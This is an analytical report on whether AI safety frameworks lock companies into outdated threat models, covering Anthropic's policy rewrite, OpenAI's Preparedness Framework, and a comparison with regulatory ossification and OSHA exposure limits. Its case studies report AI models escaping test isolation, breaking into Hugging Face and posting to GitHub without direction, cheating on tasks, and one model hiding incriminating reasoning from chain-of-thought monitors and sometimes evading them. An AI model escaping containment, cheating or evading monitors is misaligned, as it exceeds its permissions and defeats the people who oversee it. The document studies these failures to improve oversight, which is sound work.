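Mowshowitz and Karnofsky largely agree on how the promise worked but disagree on whether that was good. Mowshowitz says public anger was the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky worries that the same anger makes companies afraid to admit mistakes and correct bad policies. Any promise that relies on reputation will probably create both pressure to comply and fear of correcting mistakes.

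Another critic, who writes as aysja, objected to Anthropic removing its commitment to pause as a way to relieve pressure on its risk assessments. If the prospect of a pause tempted the company to understate risks, aysja argued, that is a reason to doubt its ability to govern itself. In aysja's view, removing the commitment takes away one temptation but leaves the company free to release dangerous models, and the conflict between safety and commercial success will grow.

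This is a strong objection to the remedy, though it accepts Karnofsky's diagnosis. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and given the judgment to someone else. Karnofsky says the company wants regular outside reviews but has committed to them only at a very high capability level, which he thinks should ideally be lower. Impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have friends throughout the AI safety community and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

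### GovAI's appraisal

GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, takes a position between Karnofsky and his critics. They disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind other developers.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when necessary, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk.
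- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

They prefer the third. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that Risk Reports cover internal-only models, which can be dangerous before release.

They worry that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such risks would attract less attention than a pause. They also worry that other companies may weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. Another concern is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment than some critics were, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

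Their list of options leaves out some intermediate ones, but they suggest two themselves. Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Making these promises would take less foresight than setting the old thresholds. A company can reserve people for safety work without knowing which danger will matter most, as long as it doesn't assign them all to specific risks in advance.

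Williams and Freund also argued that if only regulation can stop companies racing one another, Anthropic should push harder for it. The company has since done more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would also limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

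### Slowing down without a promise

Both sides' predictions were partly tested in November 2026. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead and would not create the wider deliberation needed. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any leading company slow down significantly on its own.

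Anthropic's pause at the end of November affected training as well as releases. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quoted Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" and reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

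Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors didn't seem alarmed. A single day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, and Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last for years. Still, the episode makes it harder to argue that slowing down unilaterally is always too expensive to consider. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost, but a six-week pause with a rising share price probably doesn't meet that condition.

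If Anthropic's leadership can move more than 100 people to safety work when it wants to, earlier hiring for a particular threat need not lock the company into that focus for long. Knowing which risks the transferred staff now work on would be more informative.

### Outdated threats or unaffordable promises

The testimony contains much more evidence that Anthropic couldn't afford its promises than that its threat models were out of date.

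| Complaint about the old policy | Evidence of an outdated threat model | Evidence of an unaffordable promise |
|---|---|---|
| Security work focused on stolen weights | Weak: Karnofsky still considers theft extremely important | Moderate: stopping the strongest attackers was harder than he had appreciated |
| Jailbreak protection focused on a few topics | Some: he is unsure that the narrow focus was best | Weak: Anthropic considered the cost reasonable |
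| Staff felt pressure to find models below thresholds | None | Strong: crossing a higher threshold could have forced a pause |
| ASL-4 gave staff no usable plan | None | Strong: Karnofsky saw no way to meet it in time without a pause |

People at Anthropic give different reasons for the rewrite. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also emphasized this explanation. In its announcement, the company cited ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky says that the political climate was not new and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He says colleagues give different accounts because they understood the policy's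 purpose differently, and he believes both his account and the company's are honest.

The critics are therefore largely right that competition and cost explain the end of the pause commitment. Even the design flaws Karnofsky describes mostly concern what the promises would have cost. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the change to a Pentagon pressure campaign. That dispute may have affected the timing, but it can't have been the origin of the idea, because Thomas says staff could read discussions of a similar policy as early as January 2025.

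Security is the one area where the testimony supports something like lock-in. Anthropic allocated resources according to the policy and was slow to revise it. But the testimony doesn't show that Anthropic held on to a mistaken account of the danger. The policy seems to have locked in a choice of safeguard more than a threat model, which could still leave Anthropic poorly defended against other attacks.

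More broadly, Habryka estimates that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into plans based on if-then commitments, including into organizations that test models for dangerous abilities. Karnofsky replied that interest in such tests came before the commitments and that the tests have other uses. METR's head said that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time technical jobs in AI safety, while another commenter listed more than a dozen people there with long ties to the field. Habryka also lowered his estimate of the policy's influence inside Anthropic to about 15–20% of the company's work. These figures are guesses, but if the commitments did shape hiring and grants across the field, a revision by one company wouldn't reverse that effect.

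### The witnesses

Karnofsky has reasons to defend the rewrite. He led it, he works for the company, and a commenter pointed out that he has a large financial interest in Anthropic through marriage. Describing the old policy as harmful to safety also makes its removal look better than admitting that it had become too expensive would. He provides no budgets, staff numbers or internal documents to show how much work the policy misdirected.

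On the other hand, he criticizes his own earlier work and admits to pressures that reflect badly on his employer. His account of those pressures is more credible than his judgment that the new policy is better. Thomas broadly agrees, saying the original approach led to misplaced priorities and distorted incentives, but he works for the same company. The critics also already had positions on the subject. Habryka had opposed the strategy from the start and wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models.

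Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies with frameworks seem to have given no comparable account. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes the closest equivalent, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The request fits the view that companies find it hard to hold back alone, but it isn't evidence about how safety frameworks affected the signatories' work. Without testimony from other companies, it is impossible to tell whether the distortions at Anthropic come from precommitment in general or from its unusually demanding promise to pause.

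## Which risks appeared and whether the frameworks tracked them

Comparing safety frameworks with events depends less on what insiders remember or want to defend. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, a newer OpenAI model reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic kept a model from the public because it feared what attackers would do with it. Nine US states sued OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT. The evidence on biological weapons remained ambiguous.

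The table applies the three questions about lock-in to these five cases.

| Case | Did the framework miss or misdescribe the risk after evidence of it was available? | Did decisions or resources follow the framework and not the evidence? | Did the commitment make revision late or costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Partly | Probably not much | No sign of it |
| OpenAI delays its Astra model | No | No | No sign of it |
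| Anthropic restricts its Mythos model | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| States sue over harm to ChatGPT users | Yes, by design | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Companies keep strong protections against biological weapons | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |

No case is a clear example of lock-in. Biology comes closest.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the models from the internet, but without human direction they got around its controls and searched for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI described a separate incident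 in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's framework protected testing less than release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "high" hacking ability needed safeguards before release, and only a "critical" one also needed them during development. OpenAI didn't rate any model critical until September 2026, so the development requirement didn't apply to the prototype. A model that nobody planned to release could therefore become very good at hacking without triggering either requirement.

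OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The company had run some internal tests without the protections it applies to the models its customers use. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT setup made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

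But even before release, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the prototype because the company had underestimated what it could do.

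OpenAI's assessment seems to have failed more than its written rule did. The models found and used previously unknown security flaws at two companies without human direction, which resembles the ability described in OpenAI's critical threshold. If OpenAI had rated the prototype critical in June, its framework would have required safeguards during development.

OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed a model getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant that finding was. Staff fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its training had also rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks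 in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

None of these causes depends on a promise about release. But a framework based on capability thresholds may also contribute to the danger, because testers need to see a model's full ability to find out whether it has reached a threshold, so they remove the safeguards and give it difficult, dangerous tasks. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its protections for this reason. A careful company would probably run such tests without a framework, but a framework makes them a routine part of development. The framework should therefore also specify how to contain the model during the tests.

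After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a similar problem at Meta. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the wording of OpenAI's threshold can't fully explain the breaches. Weak containment during tests seems to have been common across the industry.

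There was still evidence of the gap beforehand. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the April 2025 revision welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the planned safeguards inadequate. The critic was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that models' scores on hacking exercises then rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI warned at the time that upcoming models might reach the high level.

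The framework didn't slow the response once OpenAI understood what had happened. Within weeks, and without waiting for a new version of the framework, the company required monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If the report is right, it would suggest that OpenAI was becoming less committed to the framework rather than locked into it.

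### An old threshold that delayed a new model

OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking did affect a decision two weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that threshold. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

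A model meets the threshold if, without detailed human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organizations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The if-then commitment worked as intended, and OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

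Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known security flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate work led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first critical model.

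The threshold remained useful even though the company had to replace one of the tests. The threshold describes what a model can do to real systems, so AI progress doesn't make it obsolete the way a perfect score can make a benchmark obsolete.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections, including stricter isolation of the model during development and an alignment test that it must pass before staff can use it. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

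OpenAI might have delayed Astra anyway after such an embarrassing break-in, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the framework caused. But several measures followed directly from the critical assessment, including the extra monitoring, which began on the day of the announcement and applied only to Astra. The delay was also short, so it tells us little about whether OpenAI would accept one lasting a year.

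In a separate decision after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It used the two-week pause to secure its training systems and expand monitoring. Some of Astra's training stopped too, so the two events are easy to confuse. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The company seems to have taken these steps at its own discretion, whereas the framework required safeguards for Astra once OpenAI thought it might be critical.

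On 18 August, while Astra was still delayed, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. The company wanted a broader approach to safety throughout training and, according to Axios, told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The threshold had worked for an ability that OpenAI could name and test, but the framework gave much less guidance on training a model that might attack systems on its own.

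The new version had apparently not appeared by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November includes no new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the same three risk categories and two levels. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed standards that all AI companies would share.

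OpenAI went more than 15 weeks without revising a framework it considered inadequate, which is a long time. It had already changed its practices, so the old text wasn't holding it to the previous ones. The delay is a bigger problem for outsiders, because OpenAI can drop a rule announced in a blog post more easily than one in its formal framework.

The rewrite could also create a new lock-in risk. OpenAI now relies heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. A framework that specifically required this kind of monitoring could soon commit OpenAI to a weak safeguard. If the framework instead required OpenAI to detect a specified share of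 sabotage attempts, the company could switch methods.

### Mythos and the rise in ordinary attacks

Anthropic acted on the same danger without a formal threshold. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would limit its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that no other AI company had taken this approach with a new model at the time. Anthropic's 2024 policy had put cyberattacks on a watch list but had not committed the company to any particular response.

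If Anthropic had attended only to the risks in its framework, it would probably have released Mythos to the public sooner. Instead, it responded to what the model could do. That same week, OpenAI, whose framework did have a cyber threshold, was preparing its own product with advanced hacking abilities for a small set of partners. The two companies chose much the same safeguard despite having different frameworks, which suggests that evidence of what the models could do mattered more than what the frameworks said. But OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have seen a market for selling defensive tools to large companies.

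Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". But Anthropic had published no threshold for this risk, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the new version was safe enough or what would have kept it off the market. Because its framework didn't cover the risk, Anthropic relied on its own judgment and could just as easily have ignored the risk.

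*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

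Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was at least about eight times the spring rate. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but the figures count all unauthorized access.

This wave doesn't closely match the threat models behind either the Mythos restriction or OpenAI's critical threshold. Both concern a very capable model that finds flaws in well-protected systems. Most of the attacks the British agency described succeeded against poor security and didn't need such a model. A company can keep its strongest system from attackers without affecting what they do with a cheaper one from somebody else.

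The companies' restrictions may have prevented worse attacks, so the attacks that occurred don't show that the companies prepared for the wrong danger. A company also has little control over its rivals' open models, but it can act against illegally resold access by monitoring accounts and investigating resellers. A framework that tracked only the abilities of each company's best model would give that work no particular priority, even when it could reduce harm that is already happening.

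### Harm to vulnerable users

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes their claims that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

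OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but keeping the category probably would not have helped because its thresholds were so high. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes the critical level, which required content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief. He likens the high level to the skill of a "country-wide change agent".

The lawsuits describe a different risk, in which a chatbot can make a delusion worse by agreeing with a person who already holds it. A chatbot doesn't need unusual persuasive ability to do this.

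A test of how well a model persuades average people could therefore miss the alleged harms completely. To catch them, testers would have had to simulate long conversations with people in distress and measure whether those people ended up worse off.

Keeping the persuasion category might have helped indirectly, because researchers assigned to it might have studied how users become attached to a chatbot and noticed the danger. Mowshowitz argued that a company needs to track risks long before they become problems. But we can only guess what the persuasion researchers would have found, and the experiments on attention suggest that people with a narrow assignment often miss things just outside it.

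OpenAI's criteria for listing a risk, which favour sudden disasters, better explain why the framework didn't cover these harms. Harm to individual users builds up across many separate conversations. At a rate of one grave injury per 100,000 users, a chatbot with a billion users would gravely injure 10,000 people, enough to count as severe harm under the framework. But the injuries would happen gradually and the company would have time to respond, so the framework could exclude them.

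A company may address a risk that one of its documents leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes mental-health tests with simulated users, under the heading of health. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, has a section on harmful manipulation. Outsiders can't see whether work on catastrophic risks took staff and money away from work on vulnerable users. The lawsuits could help answer that question by making internal documents public.

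### Biology and ambiguous evidence

Companies took strong precautions against biological weapons before they could show that their models made such weapons easier to build. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the new product as having high biological and chemical capability, which activated OpenAI's own safeguards.

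*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested the assumption that AI gives beginners practical help. In this randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

Anthropic's earlier trial had found a large difference, but its participants only wrote plans, whereas the novices had to do the lab work. Advice may help much more with writing a plan than with handling cells and equipment. If so, the original threat model put too much weight on knowledge relative to practical skill.

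The result does not rule out a moderate effect. Assuming two equal groups and a 5% completion rate among novices without AI, a trial of this size would miss an increase to 14% with AI about half the time, but would almost always detect an increase to 25%. Anthropic had used the same ratios, 2.8 and 5 times, as its limits for acceptable and significant risk, although it applied them to scores on written plans. On these assumptions, the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a smaller one.

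Models had also improved by the time the results came out, a problem with slow studies that Karnofsky had described. A null result for a 2025 model can't show that a company should relax its safeguards for a model from late 2026.

In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel ones. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

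OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models were rated high in biology and chemistry, below the critical level. They were rated critical in cybersecurity. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) points out that biology nevertheless takes up 16 pages of the system card.

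The tests described there now measure more than whether a model can help amateurs. In one, a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Others measure whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology or run a simulated laboratory on its own. OpenAI hopes such tests will reveal routes to dangerous research that are hard to anticipate. So a company can stay focused on biology for years and still update its account of how the harm would happen.

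There is also evidence that testing remains useful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities. But with one layer of safeguards turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The full set of safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so the weakness the testers found was in a backup layer.

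Whether this is lock-in depends mostly on how companies respond to further evidence. In February 2026, the month Hong and colleagues published their results, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The promise makes it harder for the company to move that effort elsewhere if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. For now, keeping the protections seems justified because an epidemic is possible and models are improving rapidly. The evidence of lock-in would be much stronger if a trial with current models also found no benefit to novices and companies continued to spend as much on that threat.

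### Few cases and no comparison group

Five cases from two companies can't show how often lock-in happens. All five became public because something went badly wrong or a company chose to make an announcement. Public cases are likely to miss the early stages of lock-in, because a team that kept testing for an old danger while a new one grew might have nothing to report until the new one caused harm.

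Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the forbidden internet access in May looks like an obvious reason to stop testing. But OpenAI's staff may have seen many other anomalies that turned out to be harmless, and nobody outside the company knows how many. A fair test would compare the warnings that staff ignored before the incident with similar warnings that did not lead to one.

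Also, no comparable company built equally capable models without a framework. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold allows a partial comparison, but the two companies differ in their leaders, products and customers as well as their policies.

The frameworks aim to prevent rare catastrophes. Common harms, such as those in the lawsuits, don't show whether they work for this purpose, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that they do. Suppose that frameworks cut the annual chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The chance of three years without one would then be 86% with frameworks and 73% without them.

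Near misses are more informative because they happen more often and show which protection failed. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is useful because it separates the missing safeguards from the ignored warnings and the mistaken view of the model's ability. After every serious testing incident, companies could commit to publishing a similar account that includes the model's rating at the time and the date of the first warning. Outsiders could then check whether the same part of a framework keeps failing.

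## How government and industry safety rules fall out of date

AI companies have had safety frameworks for only about three years, so nobody can yet see what happens to one over decades. Government safety rules have a much longer record, and some have kept the same numbers for half a century while the evidence changed. After a few disasters, investigators worked out who had known about better numbers and why those people hadn't used them. Four things can keep an old assumption in a rule: the procedure for changing it, the cost of acting on a new assumption, honest belief that the old one is right, and the interests of people who would lose from a change.

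### Why agencies leave old rules alone

Regulatory ossification is a thesis from American administrative law that procedural burdens make government rules so hard to change that they go out of date. To make a binding rule, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, and then issues a final version with a short statement of its reasons. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that this simple process had acquired so many extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that agencies were beginning to look for ways around it.

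All three branches of government added to the burden. Congress required special studies, including one of each rule's effects on small businesses, which ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, criticized as too broad and not effective enough. Presidents required cost-benefit analyses and had White House staff review drafts. Most supporters of the thesis mainly blame the courts. In the early 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning (Yackee and Yackee, 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*). They expected detailed explanations, strong grounds for departing from past decisions, and proof that the agency had considered alternatives.

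Because agencies fear the courts, they do more work on a rule than judges require. An agency doesn't know which part of the rule a challenger will attack, or how strict the judges will be, so it prepares to defend every part. McGarity thought that assembling the record and writing the explanation might take more time than any other part of rulemaking.

In 1995, the law professor Richard Pierce argued that an agency will make few rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, and if courts uphold only half of the rules they review. Taken literally, his figures imply an average of 10 to 20 years for every rule that survives, assuming each defeat sends the agency back to the start.

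The same reasoning discourages agencies from changing old rules. An agency generally has to follow the full procedure to change a rule, and the change gives opponents a new chance to sue, a risk the agency avoids by leaving the rule alone. Agencies may also switch from writing rules to using other tools. In a case study, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the federal car safety agency had lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. The agency largely stopped writing new safety standards and relied on recalling defective cars.

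### What the counts found

For years, the evidence for ossification came mostly from case studies like that one. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the thesis with data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They measured the time from proposal to final rule and controlled for factors such as budgets and legal deadlines. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), their sample contained 14,495 rules, and agencies finished most of them well within two years.

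Rules reviewed by the White House tended to finish sooner than others. Review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will see. If so, the review itself may not save time, but it also can't be holding up most rules.

The earlier data began after the procedures were already in place, so the 2012 study went back to 1950. It covered all 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior made through notice and comment from then until 1990, and used 1976 as the start of the supposedly ossified period. The department manages parks, public land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes, so its rules cover many subjects.

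| Measure | Before 1976 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period than in 1955–1975. Much of the increase came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to apply the Endangered Species Act of 1973. New laws, budgets and attention from Congress seem to explain the changes in the number of rules better than procedure does.

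Rulemaking slowed down, but Yackee and Yackee point out that only 17 of the rules took five years or more, and that agencies used some of the extra time to explain their decisions. In one final rule from 1959, the department said only that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986, the Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on the size of protest signs in a Washington park.

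### Whether averages hide the important rules

Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the study had tested a claim nobody was making. Most rules are uncontroversial, and agencies can finish them quickly. Pierce limits the ossification thesis to the roughly 100 rules a year that have large economic effects and powerful opponents.

Pierce also objected that the measurement of rulemaking time had started too late. Agencies do much of the work before they publish anything, because courts reject final rules that depart too far from the proposal. A study of 90 air-pollution rules by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. From this ratio, Pierce estimated that Interior rules that seemed to take two years had taken six to eight.

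The objection about the clock is sound, but the estimate wrongly applies a ratio from complicated pollution rules to a department whose rules, by Pierce's own argument, are mostly routine. Pierce also accepts that no one had systematically measured, for a large sample of economically significant rules, how long each took from start to finish. The Yackees couldn't count the rules that agencies were too discouraged to propose. This gap matters most for old rules, because if an agency never tries to update one, there is no delay to measure.

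Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, which summarizes the advocacy group's analysis of more than 20 years of federal data, reports that the most important rules had the worst delays. Johnson, in *Ossification's demise?*, found that the EPA finished its rules from 2001 to 2005 faster than one would expect from the thesis, but that opponents challenged 75% of the economically significant ones. But when William Jordan examined 61 cases in which a federal appeals court had sent rules back to an agency between 1985 and 1995, he found that the agency recovered at least part of what it wanted in all but five. Pierce's 50% chance of defeat therefore makes rulemaking look riskier than it was.

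There is better evidence that agencies react to the threat of punishment. Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that agencies slow down when the president, Congress or the courts are likely to disagree with them. The complexity of the rules doesn't explain the pattern. Raso (2019), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies skipped rulemaking procedures for more than 90% of rules where a lawsuit was unlikely. Procedures apparently delay agencies much less when no opponent can use them.

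Agencies also update their rules more often than the thesis suggests. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues followed 183 rules from three agencies and found that the agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, with 462 revisions in total. Many changes were small, and the law lets an agency skip public comment on minor ones. But a change labeled as minor can be substantial. Wagner and colleagues describe a "correction" to a construction rule that replaced "should" with "shall", which apparently turned advice into a legal requirement. Anthropic similarly left its new definition of catastrophe out of its changelog.

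Nielson argues in *Optimal Ossification* that delay in rulemaking has value of its own, apart from the other benefits of procedure. For instance, a firm deciding whether to buy expensive safety equipment will want to know that the rule requiring it won't disappear next year. Carrigan and Mills studied economically significant rules and found that the ones agencies finished faster appeared more likely to lose in court.

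In 2024 the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) notes that some observers saw the decision as a heavy blow to rulemaking. Meanwhile, the White House has made it quicker to remove rules. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, cites Pierce's reply and normally limits the review of a deregulatory action to 28 days, or 14 if the old rule is plainly unlawful. This makes rules faster to loosen than to tighten, and a regulator should want the reverse when harm is irreversible.

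The evidence doesn't support the claim that ossification affects most federal rules, but it is much stronger for costly rules with organized opponents. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that ossification is hardly a government-wide problem and gives a median time of 401 days per rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fits the ossification account especially well, since four of its rules in the same data took an average of a decade.

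### Workplace chemical limits from 1968

OSHA sets the legal limits on how much of a chemical workers may breathe. Congress created the agency in 1970 and gave it two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 OSHA took over about 400 exposure limits, most of them from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. Wagner and colleagues note that the agency adopted its first standards in a hurry, without forming its own judgment of them.

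The hygienists revised their list every year, but the law still contained the 1968 numbers. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule that covered 428 substances. The rule tightened 212 limits and set 164 new ones. For example, it cut the limit for n-hexane, a solvent that can damage nerves, from 500 parts per million to 50. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent almost 700 deaths a year.

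Industry groups sued because they thought some limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought others were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. OSHA had grouped the substances and made general arguments about each group, but the court held that the agency had to show, for every substance, that the old limit left workers at significant risk and that industry could meet the new one. OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits in 1993, and the legal limit for n-hexane is still 500 parts per million.

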